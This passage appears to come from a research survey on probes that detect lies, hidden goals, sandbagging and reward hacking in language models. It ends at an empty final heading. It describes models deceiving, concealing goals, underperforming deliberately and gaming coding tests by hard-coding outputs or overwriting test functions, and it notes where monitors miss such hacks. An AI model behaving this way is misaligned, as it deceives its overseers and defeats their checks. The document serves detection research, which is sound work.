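Labelled examples of one kind of deception are much more useful if a detector trained on them also catches other kinds. Hollinsworth and colleagues think one detector can cover many situations if it is trained on large, varied datasets and is complex enough to use them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception is too varied for this, and that organisations should decide which kinds worry them and build a probe for each. Both groups accept that a probe trained on one narrow dataset often fails on another.

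### Probes trained on instructed lies

Much of this debate concerns the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They tried two training sets: one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and one with replies to simple role-playing scenarios. In the first, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". They inserted the same factual sentence as the model's reply to both prompts and left out its last few tokens. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence is not yet true or false, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction rather than falsehood.

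Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in more realistic situations. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers called these results promising, but not good enough for a robust defence against deception.

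One reason for caution is that the 1% refers to chat unrelated to deception. An honest reply in a situation that invites a lie, such as a trader admitting to an illegal tip, may score much higher than a recipe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that their probe may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not it is deceptive.

The detection rate also depends on a disputed threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match the published figures only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across replies. With the threshold set using whole-reply scores, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROC figures, which do not depend on a threshold.

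### Rankings that reverse

One researcher later used the same three test datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging) with five smaller open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, he trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset. Across the 30 tests on datasets the probes were not trained on, mean AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

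Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. They usually gave deceptive answers lower scores than honest ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody could know to reverse them without labelled examples of sandbagging.

A probe trained on one kind of deception can rank another kind below honest replies, and broader training can fix this. Suppose honest replies have the activation (0, 0), role-played lies (2, 0) and sandbagging (−1, 2). A difference-in-means probe trained on role-playing has the direction (2, 0). It gives honest replies a score of 0 and sandbagging a score of −2, so it ranks sandbagging below honest replies. If half of the deceptive training examples are sandbagging, the direction becomes (0.5, 1). Role-played lies then score 1 and sandbagging scores 1.5, both above the honest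 replies. One probe can therefore detect two kinds of deception that have different directions. But if sandbagging had the activation (−2, 0), opposite to role-played lies, no linear probe could score both above honest replies, and researchers would need either two probes or a nonlinear one.

The reversal on the five small models may be due more to format than to deception. The role-playing examples are free dialogue, while the sandbagging examples are answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the 1-billion-parameter model gave an AUROC of 0.99 or more, which suggests that the detector could rely on an easy shortcut. The small models also processed text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so their activations may not reflect any deception of their own. The test does not contradict the original result for Llama-3.3-70B, but it shows that high scores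 within one dataset are weak evidence of high scores on another.

EleutherAI found reversals on a wider range of data. It entered a lie-detection contest, Aletheia's Quest, in July 2026. Over about a month, two researchers and their coding agents built some 290 detector modules and tried variants on more than 30 datasets. They then ran their five remaining linear probes on 6,168 examples from 28 kinds of test data, including factual lies, secret keeping, sandbagging and made-up facts. Each probe did very well on some of the data but showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one dataset.

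These probes were also trained on narrow data. Most of the lies in the contest's development data were short factual falsehoods, such as the claim that hydrogen has atomic number 2. EleutherAI's final entry relied mainly on a text judge and on the model's assessment of its own reply. It used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. In hindsight, the team would have run many narrow probes, such as one for detecting whether the model changed its mind partway through, and used them to decide which detector should examine each reply. Each probe would then specialise in a feature of the reply rather than a kind of deception.

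### A probe for each kind

Natarajan and colleagues tested specialised probes more systematically. They again used contrasting instructions and trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, factual sentences, layers and tokens. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual sentences explained 2.5%. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar, at 71.0% and 4.5%.

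The researchers then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception from an existing classification, including evasion, bluff, forgery and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721. When the researchers instead chose the best specialised probe for each dataset, the mean was 0.797. The largest gain came on MASK questions in which the model has the correct information and is under pressure to lie. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these questions, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

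The 0.797 figure overstates how well a probe would do in practice, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results. The best of 16 probes would beat the average probe even if they differed only by chance. To check whether chance explained the advantage, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. Much of the advantage is therefore real, but a developer who doesn't know which kind of deception to expect wouldn't know which probe to choose.

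In another test, the researchers generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe for that kind beat the standard probe on 12 kinds and ranked among the top three probes on eight kinds, compared with about three kinds if the rankings were random. But on several kinds, including evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also did well. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. These six probes probably detect nearly the same thing, so a developer may need well under 16 separate detectors.

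Separate detectors also raise more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Keeping the combined rate at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06%. Correlated probes would raise fewer false alarms together, but each would also detect less deception that the others miss.

A specialised probe can avoid an error that a standard probe makes, as in one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The standard probe flags this answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to a departure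 from what the role requires, and the probe for overt lies to whether the answer is correct.

Their study doesn't settle the dispute with Hollinsworth and colleagues, because each of their probes learned from a single pair of instructions. Their "universal" probe was only the best of these, so they didn't test a probe trained on many kinds of deception at once. Cooney and colleagues came closer to doing so when they trained the standard linear probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive replies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. More varied training data alone evidently does little for a simple probe, as the median across 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others, even closely related ones. It rose from 0.84 to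 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

### Many directions for one kind of lie

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked how many directions in a model's activations could identify deception. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained a linear probe to tell the arguments apart. They then deleted the direction that the probe used, by replacing each activation *h* with

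*h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

and trained a new probe on what remained. With *w* = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). They repeated this until new probes did no better than chance, which took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for some models with 7 or 14 billion.

All the examples behind this result were of one kind of deception, in which a model argues for a wrong answer because the prompt tells it to. The result shows that this one kind of lie leaves many traces, not that there are 100 kinds of deception. Any of these traces can separate the deceptive training examples from the honest ones. Some may come from the falsehood and others from the style of a weak argument. Training a probe on these examples does not favor the traces that also occur in other kinds of deception.

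*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes an attempt to select the traces of deception that transfer to new settings. The method divides activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. The components that ordinary probes weight heavily appear to reflect surface features of the training data, while those that transfer appear to encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. A language model read the examples that most and least activated each component and judged whether the component looked like a transferable sign of deception. Probes restricted to the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap to an ideal choice of components on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a sandbagging test.

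Training on broader data can make probes rely less on some of these surface features. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on examples in several styles, they had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused the collapse. However, the style tests did not cover new kinds of deception, and the study also found that probes failed to transfer between subject areas.

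The most favourable evidence for a shared signal comes from *Rift* (2026), in which a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. A probe trained on one family of models also worked on two others, and it still worked when the researchers elicited the lie in a different way. The prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to match and repeated the language test. This rules out length as an explanation, but the probe could still be detecting an instruction to lie, which would have much the same meaning in every language.

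### Perfect aliasing

Even when a probe rates lies as more honest than truthful answers, the model may still represent the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples alone can cause this reversal. In its experiment, a simple game, the prompt tells the model whether a secret flag is 0 or 1. The model should report the flag correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

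The model doesn't answer with the digit. In each round, the prompt gives a new code, for example L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. With that code, there are four possible rounds:

| Speaker | True flag | Answer the game calls for | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |

If researchers train a truth probe only on rounds with allies, where they expect honesty, the true flag always matches the answer the game calls for in the training data. A probe trained to predict the flag therefore receives the same examples and labels as one trained to predict the answer, so the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

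The ambiguity matters once the model faces a rival, because the answer is then always the opposite of the truth. If the probe has learned to predict the answer, it gives high scores when the flag is 0 and low scores when it is 1. Swapping the two labels reverses every comparison, so it turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. On the rounds with rivals,

AUROC for the answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

An AUROC near 0 for truth is then the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the answer. It does not show that the model has hidden or forgotten the truth.

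In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards to play the game until it lied in every test round with a rival. A truth probe trained on ally rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of round reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the flag, but the first probe had learned something else.

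The random codes separate the answer from the next token, and the mixed training separates it from the truth. Without a code, the answer is also the digit the model is about to write, so a probe could do well by predicting the next token. Because the code changes from round to round, the same answer sometimes requires K and sometimes L, and the probe cannot rely on the letter. The answer and the truth agree in every round with an ally, whatever the letters mean, so only the rounds with rivals separate them.

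Good results on honest cases don't show whether a probe can detect deception. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different versions of instructions to deceive rivals, trained a new probe on the ally rounds for each version, and compared these probes with an unchanged probe from one reference version. On one version, both probes classified every held-out ally round correctly, but on the rival rounds the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

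The mixed training used about twice as many examples and included labelled lies, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the flag, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. None of the trained or instructed models deceived reliably when they had to infer the flag. Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing caused the reversals in other studies, and some of the probes in those studies had deceptive examples in their training data.

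The argument still applies to any probe trained only on honest reasoning. If a model always states the conclusion it reached, a probe cannot learn whether to track the conclusion or the statement. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar problem with the guarded diamond. A transferred probe's training data, as well as its tests, therefore needs to include cases in which the model's reasoning and output differ, such as those with secret words.

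### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to train one detector on varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 28 families of transcripts that differ in topic or format. About 76% of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to conversations from existing datasets. The false reply is "No" after an honest answer and "Yes" after a deceptive one. Both kinds of answer appear with both replies, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting only the answer or only the reply. Another 18% involve deception games, instructions or pressure to lie, or earlier disreputable behavior by the assistant. The rest cover special cases such as misreported tool results.

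The researchers compared four probe designs. Each reads six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

| Design | How it combines the activations | Parameters for Qwen3.5-397B | AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One linear probe per layer at the last token, with the scores averaged | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| Neural-network ensemble | One small neural network per layer at the last token, with the scores averaged | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
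| Covariance probe | Compresses all six layers at each token, then uses the average of the results and how they vary together across tokens | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial probe | A small transformer that moves information between tokens and then between layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

(The AUROCs for the two ensembles are averages over their six separate probes.)

At test time, the researchers add a follow-up question and insert each possible reply in turn. If "No" would be the lie, the detector's final score is

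probe score after "No" − probe score after "Yes"

This removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious topic. A conversation about fraud that scores 0.8 after either reply gets a final score of 0.

The main test used agents with a hidden task that the user had not asked for. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors that read the agents' actions but not their chain of thought reached 0.977 and 0.976. On SHADE-Arena, the four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another for the larger models, except for Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98 and the linear ensemble 0.89. Design mattered more at a low false positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and 1% of innocent steps flagged, the covariance probe caught 73% of the bad steps and the axial probe 50%. The researchers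 set these thresholds on the test data itself, which an operator could not do.

Performance on SHADE-Arena rose as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, and had not levelled off. Every training set in this comparison contained all 28 families in equal numbers, so the gain came from more examples of each family rather than more kinds of falsehood. The result supports using large datasets, but does not yet show that variety makes a detector general.

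Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader cannot identify from the transcript alone. On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China often repeat the government's position, all four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Almost all the training lies had contradicted either the preceding text or a well-known fact, so the probes had learned something that also applies when the evidence for a lie is only in the model.

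### Hidden goals: two different results

Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues had reported much worse results on models with hidden goals. They trained 13 model organisms of seven types from two Qwen models. One type invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when asked in English. Each denies its behaviour when asked about it. A probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that came from prompts, but 0.52, barely better than guessing, on the model organisms.

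Cooney and colleagues' own Did-You-Lie probe did somewhat better. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the "yes" or "no". Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why, they gave an ordinary model the system prompt behind an organism with a secret belief about the user's gender. On this model, the Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the older probe was at chance. The older probe apparently failed to generalise to this kind of secret, whereas fine-tuning seems to have made the lie harder for the Did-You-Lie probe to detect.

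The probes failed partly because the researchers had set the thresholds on ordinary chat, and those thresholds suited the new cases poorly. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the model organisms, so they still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the same seven types of organism and on the Bird Labs model. For each model, they compared denials of its real goal with denials of goals it did not have. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models and was highest on Bird Labs. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret belief about gender, and 0.63 on the model that underperforms in mathematics. The median was 0.908, a large improvement on 0.75.

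It is less clear that the training data caused the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred "No" to "Yes" when asked whether it had answered truthfully. This measure uses no trained probe, and its median AUROC was 0.913. Comparing both possible replies to a well-chosen question may therefore explain much of the improvement. On the agent tasks, however, the best probe caught more bad steps than this measure did.

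Like Cooney and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the chain of thought to select their test cases. They kept a false denial only if a monitor that read the model's reasoning also flagged it as a lie. They then hid the reasoning from the probe so that it could not rely on the model's written admission. These tests include no cases in which a model conceals a goal without reasoning about it in words, and such cases could be harder to detect.

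### Transfer between datasets and transfer between concepts

All of the detectors that were trained on FIBS or on contrasting instructions learned from labelled dishonesty, so their successes show transfer between datasets about lying, not to a concept absent from training. How much the test data differ from the training data still varies considerably. *Rift* changes the language, the model or the way of eliciting the lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues moved from instructed lies about simple facts to an agent concealing a crime. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the largest change of the three, from lies that contradict the text to lies about a goal that the text never mentions.

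Natarajan and colleagues' experiment looks most like a test of transfer between concepts, because probes trained on evasion had to detect forgery, and some succeeded. But every training pair contrasted an honest instruction with a dishonest one, so the probes could all be detecting a general signal of dishonesty. Their success is evidence that evasion and forgery overlap inside the model, but not that a probe could learn to detect forgery from examples that involve no dishonesty, as the transfer proposal requires. Gangloff's probes for mathematical structures come closer to meeting that requirement, but they detected only truth.

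The agent tasks seem to show transfer from lying to sabotage. This works because the researchers ask a follow-up question, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the agent has sabotaged the task, answering "No" is a lie. The probe has to recognise only the lie, because the information about what the agent did comes from the model. One lie detector can then cover many kinds of misconduct but, as with omissions, the question has to fit the misconduct and the model has to represent its own conduct in those terms. The model that underperforms in mathematics may not have done so at first, since adding an example of the behaviour to the conversation raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93.

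The reversals are a reason to doubt the transfer proposal, but they don't refute it. If a probe trained on role-playing fails on sandbagging, even though both sets of labels concern deception, a probe trained on secret words would have to generalize even further. However, each probe that reversed was trained on one narrow dataset, while the proposal calls for many varied concepts. A direct test would train a probe on planted secrets and other known reasoning, with no examples of lying, and apply it to the identical denials from the Bird Labs model and its honest counterpart. To succeed, the probe would have to outperform a baseline that uses the model's own preference between "Yes" and "No", which needs no training data.

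## Labelling and detecting reward hacking

Many reward hacks leave evidence in the finished work. Researchers can run a program on new inputs to check whether it does what the programmer asked, whereas labelling a lie depends on what the model believed. Labels for reward hacking are therefore plentiful in coding, and several groups have used them to train detectors. They are scarcer where checking the work is slow or expensive. Even in coding, test results don't establish what the model was trying to do.

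### Reward tests and hidden tests

The usual method in coding compares two sets of tests. The model earns its reward by passing one set, the reward tests. Researchers keep back another set, the hidden tests, which check the same task on other inputs. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year, and the reward tests expect 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. This program passes both:

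```
def february_days(year):
    if year == 2024:
        return 29
    return 28
```

A hidden test for 2020 exposes it, because it returns 28 instead of 29.

Researchers have to decide how badly a program must do on the hidden tests to count as a hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses two cut-offs. A program that scores at least 80% on the reward tests is a hack if it scores below 10% on the hidden tests, "narrow-honest" if it scores between 10% and 80%, and "robust-honest" if it scores above 80%. These cut-offs suit exploits that solve nothing, but they would miss the February program. If the hidden tests covered every year from 2001 to 2400, the program would pass 76% of them, because most years have 28 days in February, and would count as narrow-honest.

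### Cases that test results cannot settle

An honest mistake can produce the same results as a hack. A programmer who remembers only part of the leap-year rule might write this:

```
def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

This program also passes both reward tests. It gives the right answer for 2020 but the wrong one for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If 1900 and 2020 are the only hidden tests, the honest program and the hard-coded one each pass one of the two. More tests would distinguish them, because the honest program is wrong for only three of the 400 years from 2001 to 2400.

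The task may also be ambiguous. The programmer never said which calendar to use. In the Julian calendar, which Russia still used in 1900, February had 29 days that year. If the programmer meant the Julian calendar, the second program is correct and the hidden test is wrong.

Some researchers avoid hidden tests by making the reward tests contradict the task, so that only a hack can pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench. On one part of it, training in coding environments that rewarded hacks raised the hack rate of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from 3% to 38%. But a model that follows the tests because it treats them as the better guide to what the programmer wants would get the same label as a model that is cheating.

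A third difficulty is that a model may disclose its shortcut. If the first February program began with the comment "Placeholder: only handles 2024", its test results would not change, but it would no longer mislead anyone who read it. A reward hacking detector should still flag this program, but a deception detector should not.

Test results also miss hacks that fail, so *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each program two labels, one for attempting a shortcut and one for succeeding. It covers 173,561 attempts at competition problems by the open model Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns to revise its code and, in some problems, could also edit the reward tests.

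| What the model did | Attempted a shortcut | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded the expected outputs, passed the reward tests and failed the hidden ones | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted a failing test, but another test still failed | Yes | No |
| Added special cases for the reward tests to a program that also passes the hidden tests | Yes | No |
| Wrote an honest program that passed the reward tests and failed the hidden ones | No | No |

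GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts based on the problem, the original and final tests, the final program and the results. A human annotator, with help from a language model, checked 305 cases and agreed with 97% of the labels. This agreement is much higher than researchers have reported for labelling lies that depend on what a model believes.

The choice of label strongly affects how well a detector recognises attempted shortcuts. Where the model could edit the tests, only 333 of its 2,478 shortcuts in the test data succeeded, so the success label puts the other 87% in the same class as honest work. Detectors trained on that label had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, and most of them ranked shortcuts below honest work. Training on the attempt label raised the range to between 0.95 and 0.998. The gap was much smaller on problems where the model could not edit the tests,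 because most shortcuts there succeeded.

Tasks outside coding often have no equivalent of hidden tests. *Countdown-Code*, which introduces a small environment for measuring reward hacking, notes that the true reward is often expensive or impossible to compute. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built two non-coding environments that show this difficulty. In one, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by adding more claims, even if accuracy falls, so labelling a biography means checking each claim. In the other, a patient suggests a diagnosis, and the model earns partial reward for agreeing even when the patient is wrong. A doctor's reference answer can show that the model agreed with a wrong diagnosis, but not whether it was flattering the patient or had made the same mistake, which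 is as hard to determine as whether a false statement is a lie.

### Outcome and intention

A model can reason quite differently about the same hack at different points in training. One exploit in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison in the reward tests succeeds. They showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs at different points in its training and classified its reasoning about them. At step 40, the model argued that 82% of the programs were correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were not. By step 200, it argued that 14% were correct and acknowledged that 74% were not. If this reasoning reflects what the model believed, submitting such a program was usually a mistake early in training and a knowing hack later, although the test results would be identical.

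A change in behaviour doesn't establish intention. OpenAI gives the example of a model that learns, from documents in its training data, that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops. If the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer them.

The transfer proposal is about what the model is considering, and test results are only an indirect label for that. A probe trained on them may learn to detect bad code instead. That may be enough for a developer who only cares whether the code works.

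### Filtering out hacks without removing the tendency

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini shows that labels based on outcomes can miss relevant information. Researchers gave the model coding problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong, so passing them all required a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it special-cased 28% of the time.

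The researchers then built a training set with no hacks. They sampled ten responses to each problem, kept honest ones, filtered them with a language-model judge, and inspected the results by hand, finding two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 responses. They trained the model on these responses in two ways, with the original instruction in the prompt and with it removed.

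Training on honest examples with the instruction in place made the model hack less on new problems of the same kind, as expected, but training with the instruction removed made it hack more. The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on hacks. That comparison is a little unfair, because the training on hacks kept the instruction and so may have taught the model to hack only when told to.

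The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. One task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. In its response, the model considered adding a condition to get around the test, decided to write the correct logic first, and returned a correct one-line function. The filter judged only the code, but training taught the model to produce the whole response, including the reasoning about tests, for a prompt that had not asked for it.

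A language model can also pick up traits from another model's text through patterns that have no visible connection to those traits, but this mostly happens when the two models share an origin. The researchers therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less than before, but still more than when they were trained with the instruction in place. Hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot, then, explain the whole effect. Training on the code without the reasoning would better test whether the reasoning is responsible, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They don't think this mechanism explains why frontier models hack.

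Labelling a probe's training data by outcome puts responses that consider a hack but reject it among the non-hacking examples. A probe trained on such data would learn to ignore the model's consideration of a hack, even though an internal-reasoning predictor is supposed to detect it.

Rewarding the right outcome can also leave the ability to hack intact. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking in 40% of its attempts and based its reward on the hidden tests instead. Its hack rate fell to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original reward, and the rate passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

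### Hacks on request and hacks learned in training

Models often hack too rarely to provide enough examples for a dataset, so researchers prompt them to do it. Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and, where it could not edit the tests, added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The honest attempts and the hacks both followed these prompts, so a probe could not separate them by detecting whether the prompt permitted hacking. The hacks might still differ from those a model produces without permission.

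To check, the researchers removed the permission and applied their detectors unchanged. When the model could not edit the tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%. The detectors caught 70% to 87% of these at a threshold that flagged at most 0.4% of honest attempts, but there were only 37 shortcuts. When the model could edit the tests, shortcuts rose only slightly, from 16.3% of attempts to 19.5%. The opportunity to edit the tests seems to have mattered more than the permission. The detectors caught 76% to 96% of these shortcuts and flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of honest attempts.

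This is good evidence that the detectors do not depend on the permission, but the model had not learned these hacks from reward. Hacks that a model learns in training may involve different reasoning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares models that hack because of their prompt with models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others). An automated search found prompts that raised the reward, and the prompts that led to frequent hacking often described the hack in detail. Models that had learned to hack mentioned it less consistently in their chain of thought, and usually in passing. The hacks were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A probe trained on the prompted hacks could therefore learn to detect a description of the hack, which would be missing when a trained model hacks.

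The hacks a model learns also vary with its earlier training. Khursheed and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles, including never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded it for hacking. It still learned to hack. On some tasks, language-model monitors caught fewer of its hacks than they did for a model without the earlier training.

Researchers can let hacks emerge from training instead of prompting for them. In one environment, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the model's answer, and the model can replace that function by defining its own. Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before training and hacked in 79% afterwards, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. The model still learned to hack when the researchers told it that its own function would replace the original, so confusion about the function's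 purpose probably doesn't explain the hacking.

METR (2025) released MALT, a dataset of manually reviewed transcripts of agents that hacked without prompting, agents that hacked when prompted, and agents that behaved normally. Researchers could train a probe on the prompted hacks and test it on the unprompted ones.

### Labels from the model's training

The four main probe studies of 2026 took their labels from different sources: the training data of the model that wrote the text, sentences about shortcuts, the model's own assessments of programs, and the shortcuts themselves.

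Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector that gives a score at every token. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation vector with a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation *h*, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

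*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a direction learned in training. With the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), for example, the activation (3, 3) needs only the first feature, with a strength of 3. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. The hope is that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable property, whereas a single entry of *h* usually mixes several.

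Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable scoring rule, such as writing a thank-you note that is scored by how often it uses words like "grateful". They then trained autoencoders with 8,000 features on the last four layers, and a linear classifier for each layer to tell which version had produced an activation. The detector averages the classifiers' results over tokens and layers.

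For the held-out test, they fine-tuned new versions on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The detector's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines precision *p*, the share of alarms that are correct, with the detection rate *r*:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were hacks. If 80% were hacks, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

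The training labels are a larger problem, because they record which version of the model gave an answer, not whether the answer is a hack. They count every answer from the version trained on hacks as a hack, even an honest one, so the detector could learn any consistent difference between the two versions, such as their style. The results on mixtures show that the signal carries over to models with less of the same training, but they don't show that it would detect hacks a model learned in another way.

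The timing of the signal also varied. During written reasoning, Llama's scores started high and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only one point in the reasoning could work for one of these models and fail for the other.

### Shortcut and deception directions

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained their directions on text that contained no code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of an evaluation. One shortcut pair concerns a metric that counts closed support tickets. In one sentence the speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and in the other the speaker plans to fix the underlying problem. The difference-in-means direction for each concept classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

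Wu and Tang applied these directions to two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, as the models learned to solve programming problems in an environment where they could overwrite the test function. Both models first wrote their own tests, which their solutions failed. They then returned to honest attempts, and after about 25 steps learned to replace the tests with a function that only printed a success message.

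The shortcut score rose with the hack rate and was clearly higher for hacked responses than for the others. It stayed flat in a comparison run where the models could not overwrite the tests, so training alone did not explain the rise. The deception score rose only modestly, and its values for hacked and honest responses overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

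The result for deception may be weak because the direction does not transfer from sentences about hidden agendas to code, or because the models were not deceiving anyone. A small model that has learned to print "All tests passed" may have no representation of a person who would believe it. Wu and Tang favour the view that these models represent hacking as taking an opportunity rather than as a deliberate strategy. If so, even a perfect deception detector should give these hacks low scores.

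The shortcut result is encouraging because the sentences came from outside programming. However, they describe gaming a metric, which is reward hacking in another setting. The score may also depend on what the model has just written. Searching for a rewritten test function would also find these hacks, and in one small study, adding a probe to a check of the output did not improve detection.

### Predicting hacks before they are common

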